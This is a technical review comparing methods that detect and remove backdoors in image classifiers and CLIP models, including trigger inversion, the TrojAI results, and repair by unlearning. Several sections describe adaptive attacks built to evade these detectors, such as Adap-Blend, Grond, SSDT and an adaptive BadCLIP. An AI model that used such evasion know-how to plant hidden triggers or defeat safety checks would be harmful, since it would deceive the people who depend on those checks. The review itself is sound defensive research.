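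BTI-DBF fared no better when others tested it. Xu, Liu and colleagues missed most of the patch, blend and warp backdoors with it, although its designers had identified the target every time for all three types. Its accuracy in their test, counting the 20 clean networks, was 62.5% for patch backdoors and 67.5% for warp backdoors. Mirzaei and colleagues got 84.0% and 86.8% when they ran BTI-DBF for their DISTIL paper.

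### BAN's comparison on three architectures

The BAN paper has the largest of these comparisons. For each of three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each of five attacks. The counts below combine the three architectures, so each is out of 60. BTI-DBF* is the version of BTI-DBF with a penalty on the size of the feature mask. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

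| | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF* | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended pattern | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean networks flagged by mistake | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
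| Average accuracy as published | 60.6% | 59.2% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy if clean networks count for half | 76.3% | 75.5% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 98.3% |

Methods that flag many networks do well on the published averages. Only one network in six was clean, so a detector that flagged every network would score 83.3%, higher than FeatureRE or UNICORN. UNICORN did flag every network on its default settings, so the changes that Xu, Liu and colleagues made to turn it into a usable detector lowered its average.

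If clean networks count for half of the score, UNICORN drops slightly below Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE is about level with it. Both find many backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses, but they also raise more false alarms. BTI-DBF* and BAN stay well ahead on either measure.

False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, because most networks that people download presumably have no backdoor. If 10 out of 1,000 had one, then at the rates in the table UNICORN would flag about 8 of those 10, along with 330 of the 990 clean ones. Even a method that raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and at that rate it would flag nearly 60 of the 990.

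Abbasi and colleagues write in their survey that many classical reverse-engineering tools work on reusable patches but struggle with input-aware triggers. Consistent with this, Neural Cleanse and TABOR flagged 112 of 120 patch backdoors but none of the 120 input-aware ones. BTI-DBF* is an exception and did about equally well on both types.

There are far fewer results to compare for larger images. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran only BTI-DBF, BTI-DBF* and BAN on Tiny-ImageNet and their 200-class ImageNet subset, because the other methods were too slow. They reported that FeatureRE takes more than two hours per class with default settings, or over 400 hours for a full scan. Its designers had reported 2.5 hours for a scan of 200 classes, but they used a scheduler to skip unpromising labels, which may account for much of the difference.

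BAN's own 97% is, of course, a designers' figure too.

### Why does the oldest method do so well on patches?

Neural Cleanse flagged 115 of the 120 networks with a patch or a blended pattern, and it flagged no clean networks. Of the same 120, BTI-DBF* flagged 108, UNICORN 104 and FeatureRE 94. In the BTI-DBF paper, Neural Cleanse also beat FeatureRE on all three fixed patterns on CIFAR-10. Even in the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers, K-arm, which searches for patches, had the best score on patches.

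Xu, Liu and colleagues blame the newer methods' reliance on prominent backdoor features, which they trace to the penalty terms that these methods add to handle harder attacks. The terms steer the search towards strong features and away from the weaker ones that a patch leaves.

The detection counts don't fit this explanation very well. If the newer methods depended on prominent features, they should do better on the warp, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, which supposedly have such features, than on the patch and the blend. But FeatureRE flagged 65% of the first group and 78% of the second, UNICORN 77% and 87%, and BTI-DBF* 84% and 90%. Only the original BTI-DBF shows the expected pattern, at 77% and 13% on ResNet-18, though the warp is an exception.

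A simpler explanation is that a patch is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse assumes, so its search has few ways to go wrong. A U-Net can change a picture in far more ways, most of them unrelated to the patch. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, found the same pattern with older detectors. Neural Cleanse did well on patches but failed when the trigger slightly changed the value of a single pixel. PT-RED, which searches for small changes added to the picture, did well on that trigger but badly on patches.

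A defender who doesn't know the trigger type could therefore run Neural Cleanse alongside a newer method. Judging by the BAN test, this would add few false alarms, but the defender would also have to search for a trigger for every label.

### Why do the tests disagree?

FeatureRE's drop on the warping trigger, from 18 of 20 (90%) to 18%, may be partly because the tests scored different things. FeatureRE's own test scores the recovered activations, while Xu, Huang and colleagues scored the recovered images. As the four-feature example showed, a trigger can pass the first test and fail the second.

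Their measure also suits BTI-DBF, which trains a single generator without a target label. FeatureRE and UNICORN produce a trigger for each candidate label, so the tester must first choose among them, and a poor choice lowers the score even when the right trigger is in the set.

Settings matter at least as much. Xu, Huang and colleagues ran competing methods on their default settings, which may not have suited the networks. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tried the default settings, FeatureRE didn't work even on patches, and UNICORN flagged every network. They then loosened FeatureRE's limits, raising the one on feature spread from 0.25 to 1.2, and tightened UNICORN's, which gave both methods settings that their designers wouldn't have chosen. One of the changes was a 1% mask limit. In the UNICORN paper, that limit had made the recovered patch much less like the real one.

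The networks also differed. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained theirs for 300 passes through the data with an initial learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.1, while Xu, Liu and colleagues used 200 passes and a rate of 0.01. The first group's patch was 2 × 2 pixels and the second group's was 3 × 3. Any of these differences could change how the network stores the backdoor, but neither comparison varies them one at a time, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

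A shortage of clean images probably does not explain FeatureRE's decline. Its designers used 100 images on CIFAR-10, while Xu, Liu and colleagues used 500 and Xu, Huang and colleagues used 2,500.

The ranking of two detection methods can reverse when the network architecture changes. Of 20 VGG16 networks backdoored with BppAttack, FeatureRE flagged 5 and UNICORN flagged 15. On DenseNet121, FeatureRE flagged 16 and UNICORN flagged 8. False alarms also varied with architecture, as BTI-DBF* flagged no clean ResNet-18 networks but flagged 6 of the 20 clean VGG16 networks.

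Chance could also explain some of the differences between tests. A detector that flags 18 of 20 networks has an observed rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. For 14 of 20, the interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the two overlap. UNICORN's false alarms on ResNet-18 rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20 between tests, a difference that could be due to chance if taken alone. But UNICORN also flagged 14 of the 40 clean networks with the other two architectures, so the increase seems more likely to be real.

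Each percentage in the BTI-DBF paper comes from 50 trials on only ten networks. Runs on the same network probably tend to succeed or fail together, so these trials are less informative than 50 independent ones would be. But neither chance nor correlated runs can explain BTI-DBF's drop from a perfect score on the blend to 0 of 20.

### Inversion in the TrojAI rounds

The TrojAI competitions avoid one weakness of all these comparisons, because the teams that entered detectors did not choose the test networks. Separate test teams ran the evaluation and kept the networks hidden from the entrants. Reese and colleagues list results for 17 rounds, five of them on image classifiers, and report that trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds.

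The scores below are AUCs (the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one), for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Image-classification round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

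The two stronger teams had very consistent results. Inversion also did well in two rounds on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93.

The programme also used cross-entropy to score how well each detector's stated probabilities matched the truth. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A detector that gave every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score 0.69. Purdue and SRI scored between 0.30 and 0.48 on the image classifiers. Indiana's entries ranked networks somewhat better than chance but scored 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35, so a defender who took their probabilities at face value would have done better to assume 50% for every network.

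The competition's image rounds mostly used polygons and filters, so their results support inversion for those triggers but not for warps or input-aware triggers, which researchers find hardest to recover. Reese and colleagues quote high figures for FeatureRE and UNICORN, but these come from the designers' own experiments, not from the competition.

The list of 17 rounds is also based on a broad definition of inversion. It includes two rounds with game-playing agents, for which SRI describes a method that examines how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input. SRI says this method doesn't explicitly invert a trigger.

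Reese and colleagues note, among other limits, that inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, and that it often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. Both limits are directly relevant to the disagreements above. In one object-detection round, entrants had ten minutes per network, while existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average.

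The main alternative to trigger inversion in the programme was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running any images through it. It was much faster than inversion and worked best on small networks when the defender had other networks for reference. Its performance dropped more than inversion's as networks grew.

### How researchers usually test defences

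*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Patches and blends were the most common attacks. Only about 5% of papers reported running times, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean network.

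By these standards, the inversion papers are better than average. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all test on ImageNet subsets and on triggers other than patches, and they report running times. But the identification test in the BTI-DBF paper doesn't measure false alarms.

Abad and colleagues also reran about 15 defences, mostly ones that repair a network or clean its training data. They used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. When they repeated one set-up ten times, the attack success rate after defence varied a lot from run to run for more than half of the defences. Testing with a single run per network, which is common in this literature, can therefore give a misleading ranking.

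A smaller part of the study tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on sets of ten backdoored networks. The detectors caught successful patch backdoors across architectures, as well as backdoors from AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. They missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures.

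These results are limited evidence. Four of the researchers also worked on BAN, so this isn't an independent test of that method. Abad and colleagues describe only backdoored networks in this part, so we can't tell how often the methods raise false alarms, which was the main problem with UNICORN. The results for warps are hard to interpret because the backdoors were weak, so a miss could be due to either the detector or the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the WaNet trigger worked on only 34% to 48% of pictures, depending on the architecture, while the attacks in the inversion papers usually succeed more than 95% of the time.

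### A detector that reconstructs no trigger

A defender who only wants to know whether a network has a backdoor may not need inversion. MM-BD, by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger, assuming anything about its form, or using clean images. It is therefore a useful baseline for inversion methods, which should detect more backdoors than MM-BD, or offer something else, to justify the extra work.

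For each class c, MM-BD searches over all possible pictures for the one that the network assigns to c by the widest margin:

r(c) = max over x of [ g(c, x) − max over k ≠ c of g(k, x) ]

Here g(c, x) is the score for class c before the network converts scores to probabilities. The search starts from 30 random pictures and keeps the best result. The final picture need not look like anything recognizable, and the defender uses only the margin.

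Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large margin over the other classes. Pictures in an ordinary class vary (birds differ in species and viewing angle, for example), but a trigger repeats the same signal throughout the poisoned pictures. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target's score and lowers the others. The researchers expect this to hold for sample-specific triggers too, because such triggers still resemble each other in the network's features.

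They illustrate the idea with a simple linear network, where the score for class c is w(c)·x, a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose training makes the network classify every training picture correctly by a margin of at least τ. Take a clean picture x of class s, and a poisoned copy x + v with the target label t:

- for the clean picture, w(s)·x − w(t)·x ≥ τ
- for the poisoned copy, w(t)·(x + v) − w(s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

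Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves w(t)·v − w(s)·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone therefore favours the target over class s by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for ordinary pictures. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove that the target will stand out, because it sets a minimum for the target but no maximum for the other classes.

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a probability distribution H to the margins of all the other classes and computes

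p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and H(r_max) is the probability that an ordinary class has a smaller margin than the largest one. It flags the network if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin that exceeds 99% of the fitted distribution gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086, so the network passes. A margin that exceeds 99.9% gives p = 0.009, and MM-BD flags the network. The threshold should produce false alarms on about 5% of clean networks if the fitted distribution is right, and nobody has to tune it on networks with known backdoors.

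Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with six older detectors, including Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS. They kept MM-BD's threshold fixed but chose the best threshold for each older detector, which favors those detectors more than the default settings in the BTI-DBF test. They counted a detection as correct only if the detector also identified the right target label. They report that MM-BD did well on all the trigger types in the comparison, and that it also works on warps and sample-specific triggers.

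The BTI-DBF and BAN comparisons both omit MM-BD, which doesn't produce a trigger, so they don't show whether the newer inversion methods detect more than it does. BAN also doesn't produce a trigger, and it ranked first in its designers' own comparison. The case for reconstructing a trigger for detection alone is therefore weaker than the inversion papers suggest.

MM-BD needs a backdoor with a fairly high attack success rate. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a badly unbalanced training set, like a backdoor, can give one class an unusually large margin. Some clean classes also have features so uniform that they behave much like a planted trigger, and the researchers describe ruling these out as an open problem.

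## What happens when the attacker designs the backdoor to defeat the search?

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all assume that a network keeps the trigger's effect separate from the features it uses for ordinary pictures. FeatureRE and UNICORN copy the suspected trigger activations into other pictures, where they should also produce the target label. BTI-DBF divides the features into a benign group and a remainder. In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues call trigger activations and ordinary ones "orthogonal", meaning that changing one kind doesn't alter the effect of the other. Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF also relies on this separation to some extent.

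In an adaptive attack, the attacker controls the training, knows how the defence works, and tries to train a backdoor that defeats it. The backdoored network still needs high accuracy on clean images, or the customer will reject it, and the trigger still has to work.

### Does mixing the features cost the attacker anything?

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against an adaptive patch backdoor they designed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that makes the effect of the trigger's activations depend on the rest of the image.

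| | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE's detection accuracy | 98% | 65% |
| Benign accuracy | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| Attack success rate | 99.98% | 93.7% |

The 65% accuracy includes clean networks, so it overstates how well FeatureRE detects adaptive backdoors. FeatureRE had flagged all 20 ordinary backdoors. If the adaptive test again used 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks and produced one false alarm, FeatureRE flagged only 7 of the 20 adaptive backdoors.

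Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of hiding must cost the attacker something, because a layer that mixes benign and backdoor features will do worse at one of its two jobs. A small network with three features, a₁ to a₃, shows how that could happen. Its head computes these scores:

- first class: a₁ + a₂
- second class: a₂ + a₃
- target class: a₁ + a₃ − a₂

A clean picture with features (3, 1, 0) scores 4, 1 and 2, so the network assigns it to the first class. Suppose the trigger sets both a₁ and a₃ to 3. The features become (3, 1, 3), the scores become 4, 4 and 5, and the network predicts the target class. The trigger is an unusual combination of ordinary features and has no feature of its own.

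The attack can go wrong in two ways. If a picture has a₂ = 2, its triggered features are (3, 2, 3), which score 5, 5 and 4, so the trigger fails. A clean picture with features (3, 0, 2) scores 3, 2 and 5, so the network wrongly assigns it to the target class.

The second loss occurs only if such clean pictures exist. A ResNet-18 has 8,192 features, and presumably many combinations of them never occur in a clean picture. The argument therefore shows only that mixing can cause this loss.

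The experiment is similarly limited because Wang and colleagues report only one loss term at one strength, used with the simplest kind of trigger. A more skilful attacker might hide the backdoor equally well with less loss of accuracy. In this test, the error rate on clean pictures more than doubled, from 5.7% to 12.6%, which a customer who knows how well a ResNet-18 usually does on CIFAR-10 would probably notice.

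### Attacks that cost less

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2023) introduced Adap-Blend, an attack that weakens latent separation, the tendency of triggered and clean images to lie apart in feature space. The attacker changes only the training data, making the link between the trigger and the target label less consistent.

Xu, Huang and colleagues used Adap-Blend to test BTI-DBF. The backdoored network had a benign accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 93.1% for their ordinary blend backdoor, but its trigger worked on only 81.5% of pictures, compared with 97.3%. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument, under which either benign accuracy or the trigger's success rate could fall.

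But Xu, Koffas and colleagues got a different result when they trained Adap-Blend networks for their 2025 study. Their trigger worked on 99.7% of pictures, and benign accuracy was 92.7%, 1.7 percentage points lower than with their ordinary blend. The drop in benign accuracy seems to depend on the details of the training.

Xu, Huang and colleagues also designed an attack, Adaptive BadNets, against the first step of BTI-DBF. That step looks for a split in which the head misclassifies clean pictures when it receives only the remainder. They therefore trained a patch-backdoored network until the head could classify clean pictures from the remainder too. Benign accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.8% with an ordinary patch to 92.5%, and the trigger worked on 99.98% of pictures, compared with 99.88% for the ordinary patch.

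A third test used the composite attack, whose trigger mixes features of ordinary classes, much as in the three-feature example. The backdoored model had a benign accuracy of 92.8%, and the attack had a success rate of 97.1%.

BTI-DBF's two defences worked against all three attacks. One trains a second generator to remove triggers from incoming pictures, and the other retrains the network to ignore the recovered trigger. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked.

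| Attack | No defence | Cleaning the pictures | Retraining the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 81.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Adaptive BadNets | 99.98% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Composite | 97.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

These figures measure how well BTI-DBF repairs a network. Xu, Huang and colleagues don't report how often it identified the target label for these attacks, so a defender can't tell from the figures whether it would recognise such a network as backdoored. They also don't report what retraining on clean pictures alone would have achieved. Xu, Koffas and colleagues make that comparison for Adap-Blend. The trigger still worked 98.7% of the time after retraining on clean pictures alone, but 7.1% of the time after BTI-DBF's retraining, so the recovered trigger evidently contributed to the repair.

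Adaptive BadNets is a weaker test than it appears. The attacker computes one feature mask and trains the network against it, but the defender learns a new mask from the finished network. BTI-DBF's defences also repeat the inversion five times, updating the network or the cleaning generator in between. Xu, Huang and colleagues suspect this repetition is an important reason the defences withstood the attack.

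### What BAN's test of two hidden backdoors found

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested BAN and five other detectors on two attacks meant to make backdoor features hard to distinguish from benign ones. One was SSDT, by Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Its trigger varies from picture to picture and works only on pictures of one source class. In this test, it made the networks classify cars as aeroplanes. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks each method flagged.

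| Method | Adap-Patch | SSDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 18 | 0 |
| TABOR | 15 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 17 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF* | 20 | 20 |
| BAN | 20 | 20 |

In the results Xu, Liu and colleagues report, every method flagged at least three quarters of the networks with the first attack, and BTI-DBF* did as well as BAN on both attacks. These counts don't support their claim that BAN resists both attacks while the other methods fail.

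It is also unclear what the first attack was. The tables list it as Adap-Patch, a relative of Adap-Blend that uses patches, but the text calls it Adap-Blend and describes a blended Hello Kitty picture. Whichever it was, hiding the backdoor caused no visible loss in performance, with a benign accuracy of 94.2% and an attack success rate of 99.8%.

The searches that failed on SSDT may have had the wrong objective. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and UNICORN look for a change that sends pictures of every class to the target, so they can miss a trigger that works only on cars. FeatureRE's published procedure searches each pair of source and target classes, which should suit SSDT better, but Xu, Liu and colleagues apparently ran it once per target class. They attribute the failures to SSDT's backdoor features lying close to the benign ones, but that doesn't explain why BTI-DBF*, which works by separating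 the two, still flagged all 20 networks.

SSDT was much easier to remove than to find. When Xu, Koffas and colleagues retrained a network backdoored with SSDT on only clean images, the trigger's success rate fell from 90.3% to 0.7%.

Neither attack is strictly adaptive towards BAN. Both target latent separation, whereas BAN depends largely on noise added to the network's weights, and neither attacker tried to make the network behave normally under that noise. BAN's perfect score is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The test also included no clean networks, so it couldn't measure false alarms. This matters most for UNICORN, which flagged all 20 networks with the first attack but had raised many false alarms in the main comparison.

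### Backdoors with less prominent features

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks and a new one, Grond, against 17 defences. Grond makes the backdoor less prominent by using a faint trigger that resembles the target class's features as the network represents them, and by keeping the backdoor from concentrating in a few neurons during training.

Networks trained with three different proportions of poisoned data had benign accuracy between 93.4% and 94.4%, similar to networks with ordinary backdoors. The trigger worked on 92.9% to 98.0% of pictures. Of the 60 networks, FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none, TABOR flagged 7, Neural Cleanse 8 and BTI-DBF 11.

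These counts make inversion look helpless, but much of the failure may have other causes:

- Xu, Koffas and colleagues ran FeatureRE on its default settings. In their earlier BAN paper, they had reported that those settings failed even on ordinary patches.
- They used the original BTI-DBF, which had already missed most patch and blend backdoors in the BAN tests. Its 11 out of 60 on Grond is no clear decline.
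- They remark that UNICORN tends to report every class as a target, even in clean networks. Its score of zero may therefore reflect how they counted detections.

Neural Cleanse's drop in detection is clearer, since it found nearly all the patch backdoors in the BAN tests. But Grond's trigger covers the whole image, so it doesn't suit a patch search anyway. The comparison doesn't include BAN.

(The BAN researchers' earlier retuning of FeatureRE and UNICORN would have made a fairer test.)

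The repair results are more informative. Xu, Koffas and colleagues conclude that backdoors with less prominent features resist more defences. The next table shows how often each trigger still worked after BTI-DBF's retraining, and how prominent they judged each backdoor's features to be.

| Attack | Backdoor features | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | Prominent | 1.6% |
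| BppAttack | Prominent | 2.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | Prominent | 4.9% |
| Adap-Blend | Less prominent | 7.1% |
| Grond | Less prominent | 88.7% to 99.0% |
| Narcissus | Less prominent | 98.1% |
| AdvDoor | Less prominent | 100% |

The pattern is striking, even though their measure of prominence, the loss on the remaining features, is hard to interpret without the loss of a blind guess for comparison. The three triggers that survived also all exploit features the network already associates with the target class. BTI-DBF's first step would tend to classify such features as benign, and its generator must then leave them unchanged, so the search would steer away from the trigger.

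That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary blend of random noise also had a 100% success rate after the retraining. In Xu, Huang and colleagues' own test, BTI-DBF had cut the success rate of a fainter blend to 7.9%.

Grond's advantage over older attacks is larger against defences that do not recover a trigger. FT-SAM, which retrains a network in a way that shrinks unusually large weights, cut the success rate of every older attack to 24% or less, but Grond's trigger still worked on 77% to 80% of pictures.

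### Triggers hidden among the picture's own features

A trigger can also overlap with the features that identify what is in the picture. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two such attacks on a network that recognises 83 celebrities. CASSOCK places a coloured square over the face, and HCB uses a feature that occurs naturally in photographs, here a smile.

When Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser, it tended to produce a face instead of the trigger. A search for a change that makes the network classify images as Hugh Jackman can succeed by adding his features. They argue that the search is more likely to settle on these features than on the trigger because the network was trained on them for much longer.

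Their method therefore names no target. It pushes each picture away from its own class and records which label the network gives instead. Pictures from a class affected by a backdoor change label sooner and more often. The defender then trains a second network, fₛ, on clean pictures and compares it with the suspect network f:

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖fₛ(x) − fₛ(xᵢ)‖

Here xᵢ is the picture x with a small disturbance at position i. Eyes and mouths matter to both networks, so their effects largely cancel. The method discards the positions with the highest and lowest values of Eᵢ and searches for the trigger only at the rest.

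The table gives the share of affected classes that each method found.

| Method | CASSOCK | HCB (smile) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate Trigger | 99% | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 72% |
| GangSweep | 56% | 62% |
| MESA | 50% | 60% |

Sun, Zhang and colleagues say both attacks defeat all existing defences, yet Neural Cleanse found 95% of the classes that CASSOCK affected. The result for the smile is better evidence that overlapping triggers are hard to find. All three rival methods date from 2019 or 2020, so the comparison doesn't show how FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF would perform.

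The claim that no attack evades the method is also premature. CASSOCK and HCB are older than Isolate Trigger, and none of these tests included a backdoor designed to defeat it. The second network is a likely weak point. A defender with few clean images could train only a poor second network, and a trigger that relied on features important to both networks would partly cancel along with those features.

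### Triggers that work only when exact

Even a perfectly separate trigger can be hard to find. An inversion method adjusts its candidate trigger in small steps, each in a direction that raises the target class's score. This works only if changes that merely resemble the trigger also raise the score, since otherwise the score does not indicate that the candidate is close. Ordinary backdoors meet this condition because networks generalise from the training trigger to similar ones.

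Xu, Liu and colleagues discuss this briefly, citing *Gradient Shaping* by Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), which studies how attackers can resist inversion. The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which the network's output changes as the picture changes. When it is higher, the output can change more steeply around triggered pictures. The trigger then works only within a smaller radius, which makes inversion less effective.

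Suppose the target class leads by 6 points when the trigger is exact. If the lead shrinks by at most 2 points per unit of change in the trigger, every candidate less than 3 units away still works. If it can shrink by 20 points per unit, only candidates less than 0.3 units away are certain to work. This faster drop makes the trigger harder to find for any search that follows gradients, whether the search limits the pixels or the features.

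*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) includes an adaptive attack of this kind. The defence checks versions of CLIP adapted to a new task by prompt tuning, which learns a short prompt instead of retraining the whole model. For each label, it makes one pass through 1,000 unrelated pictures, searching for a faint change that makes the model predict that label. It flags a label when the search succeeds unusually quickly and the recovered trigger works on at least half the pictures.

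The original attack, BadCLIP, changes each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. In the adaptive version, the attacker also trains the model to give the correct label when the trigger is slightly disturbed. Across ten datasets, average accuracy on clean pictures was 81.6%, compared with 81.7% for the original attack. But the trigger's success rate fell from 99.0% to 64.1%, and on classes the attacker had not used in tuning, it fell from 96.7% to 48.0%.

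The researchers count 8 of the 10 adaptive backdoors as detected, but only 7 meet their own thresholds. For two datasets, one of textures and one of human actions, the recovered trigger worked on only about 31% of pictures. For a third, of satellite images, the anomaly score was 1.66, below the threshold of 2.

In 7 of the 10 models, the recovered trigger worked more often than the attacker's. On food photographs, for example, it worked on 95.0% of pictures, compared with 56.4% for the attacker's. The recovered triggers don't seem to be ordinary adversarial changes, since on a clean model that the researchers examined in detail, the search found none that worked more than about 34% of the time for any label. The attacker had made the model reject random disturbances of one trigger, but the search found other changes that still set off the backdoor.

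The researchers conclude that any adaptation to avoid detection "would inevitably harm the attacker's objective". Testing one attack on one kind of model can't establish that, and the harm varied widely even in these tests. On aircraft photographs, the adaptive trigger still worked on 93.0% of pictures from the classes used in the tuning, though CLIP-Inspector detected that model too.

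## Is the recovered trigger the attacker's trigger, and does unlearning it remove the backdoor?

In most of the CLIP-Inspector tests, the recovered trigger worked more often than the attacker's, so it probably wasn't an exact copy. Researchers disagree about whether the difference matters.

Wang and colleagues, who designed FeatureRE, mark a network as malicious if their search finds any working trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues agree that any working trigger is enough for detection, and argue that detection is therefore easier than people had assumed. Xu, Huang and colleagues, who designed BTI-DBF, want the recovered triggered images to be close to the real ones in feature space. They believe earlier methods recover triggers badly and that this partly explains why repairs based on those methods often fail.

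Any working trigger seems to be enough for detection, provided the search finds nothing comparable in clean networks. Repair is harder, because the repaired network has to resist the attacker's own trigger, which the defender has never seen.

### Triggers that work but don't match

A recovered trigger can succeed often without closely resembling the attacker's trigger. In the UNICORN tests, for example, the recovered BppAttack trigger succeeded more often than the recovered warp but resembled its original less.

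Appearance is an equally imprecise guide. Xu, Huang and colleagues show example pictures in which only BTI-DBF reliably recovers the shape of the CIFAR-10 triggers, including the coloured marks of the input-aware attack, but the recovered colours can differ from the attacker's. They suggest that a network learns to detect the presence of a coloured mark, not its exact colour.

The evidence is mixed on whether recovered triggers are close to the real ones in feature space. In Wang and colleagues' plots of nine pictures each for a filter, a blend and the SIG stripes, FeatureRE's triggers were close to the real ones. In a similar plot by Xu, Huang and colleagues for the input-aware attack, the triggers from FeatureRE and UNICORN were far from the real ones. Both results can be right, since the plots cover different attacks.

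### Flipping the suspected activations

FeatureRE repairs a network without retraining it. It reverses the sign of every activation in its feature mask:

Flip(aᵢ) = −aᵢ if the mask covers activation i, and aᵢ otherwise

In the earlier four-feature network, a triggered picture with features (3, 1, 0, 5) scores 4, 1 and 10. Flipping the sign of a₄ gives (3, 1, 0, −5), which scores 4, 1 and −10, so the network predicts the first class again. A clean picture with a₄ = 0 doesn't change. If the mask covers the wrong activations, the trigger keeps working and accuracy on clean pictures may drop.

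Wang and colleagues report that the flip reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of benign accuracy. The average covers five set-ups, of which three used a warp, one a filter and one the input-aware attack. In other tests, the success rate after the flip was 1.2% for an all-to-all patch, 2.6% for a clean-label attack and 1.2% for the stripes. The mask has to be large enough, because the warp still succeeded 57.75% of the time when they limited the mask to 1% of the features instead of 5%.

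Two other groups tested the flip on a wider range of triggers. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger still worked on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column, from the BTI-DBF paper, shows how often FeatureRE's recovered trigger pointed to the right target label.

| Trigger | Designers' test | BTI-DBF test | BAN test | Right label identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | – | 35.4% | 99.8% | 82% |
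| Blended pattern | – | 40.5% | 39.3% | 92% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 18% |
| Input-aware | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 22% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | – | 100% | 98.1% | 16% |

The three papers report similar results for the warp and the input-aware attack, the two triggers they all tested, but the two later tests differ widely on the patch. The very low average in the FeatureRE paper therefore seems correct for the warp and the input-aware attack, and the failures occur on triggers that the paper did not test. It reports no repair result for an ordinary patch with a single target label.

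The 99.8% for the patch may be partly due to the settings. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran this repair with FeatureRE's default settings, which they had changed for their detection tests. Xu, Huang and colleagues also used the defaults, and the flip left BppAttack intact in their test too. On other datasets, they found that the blend still worked on 100% of traffic signs and 99.99% of ImageNet pictures after the flip.

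The last column of the table is evidence against the view that repair depends on precise recovery. FeatureRE's triggers usually pointed to the wrong label for the warp and the input-aware attack, yet the flip removed those two backdoors almost completely. For the patch and the blend, the triggers usually pointed to the right label, but the flip worked much less well. One possible reason is that the label comes from the recovered pictures, whereas the flip uses only the feature mask. The mask may cover the right activations even when the pictures don't set off the backdoor.

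### Retraining on the recovered trigger

BTI-DBF's repair, called unlearning, adjusts the network's weights w while the trigger generator F stays fixed:

minimise over w:  average of [ L(f(x), y) + L(f(F(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(F(x))‖ ]

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean pictures. The second trains it to give pictures with the recovered trigger their correct labels, and the third moves the features of each triggered picture closer to those of its clean version. The defender then runs the inversion again on the partly repaired network and retrains on the new trigger, for five rounds in all.

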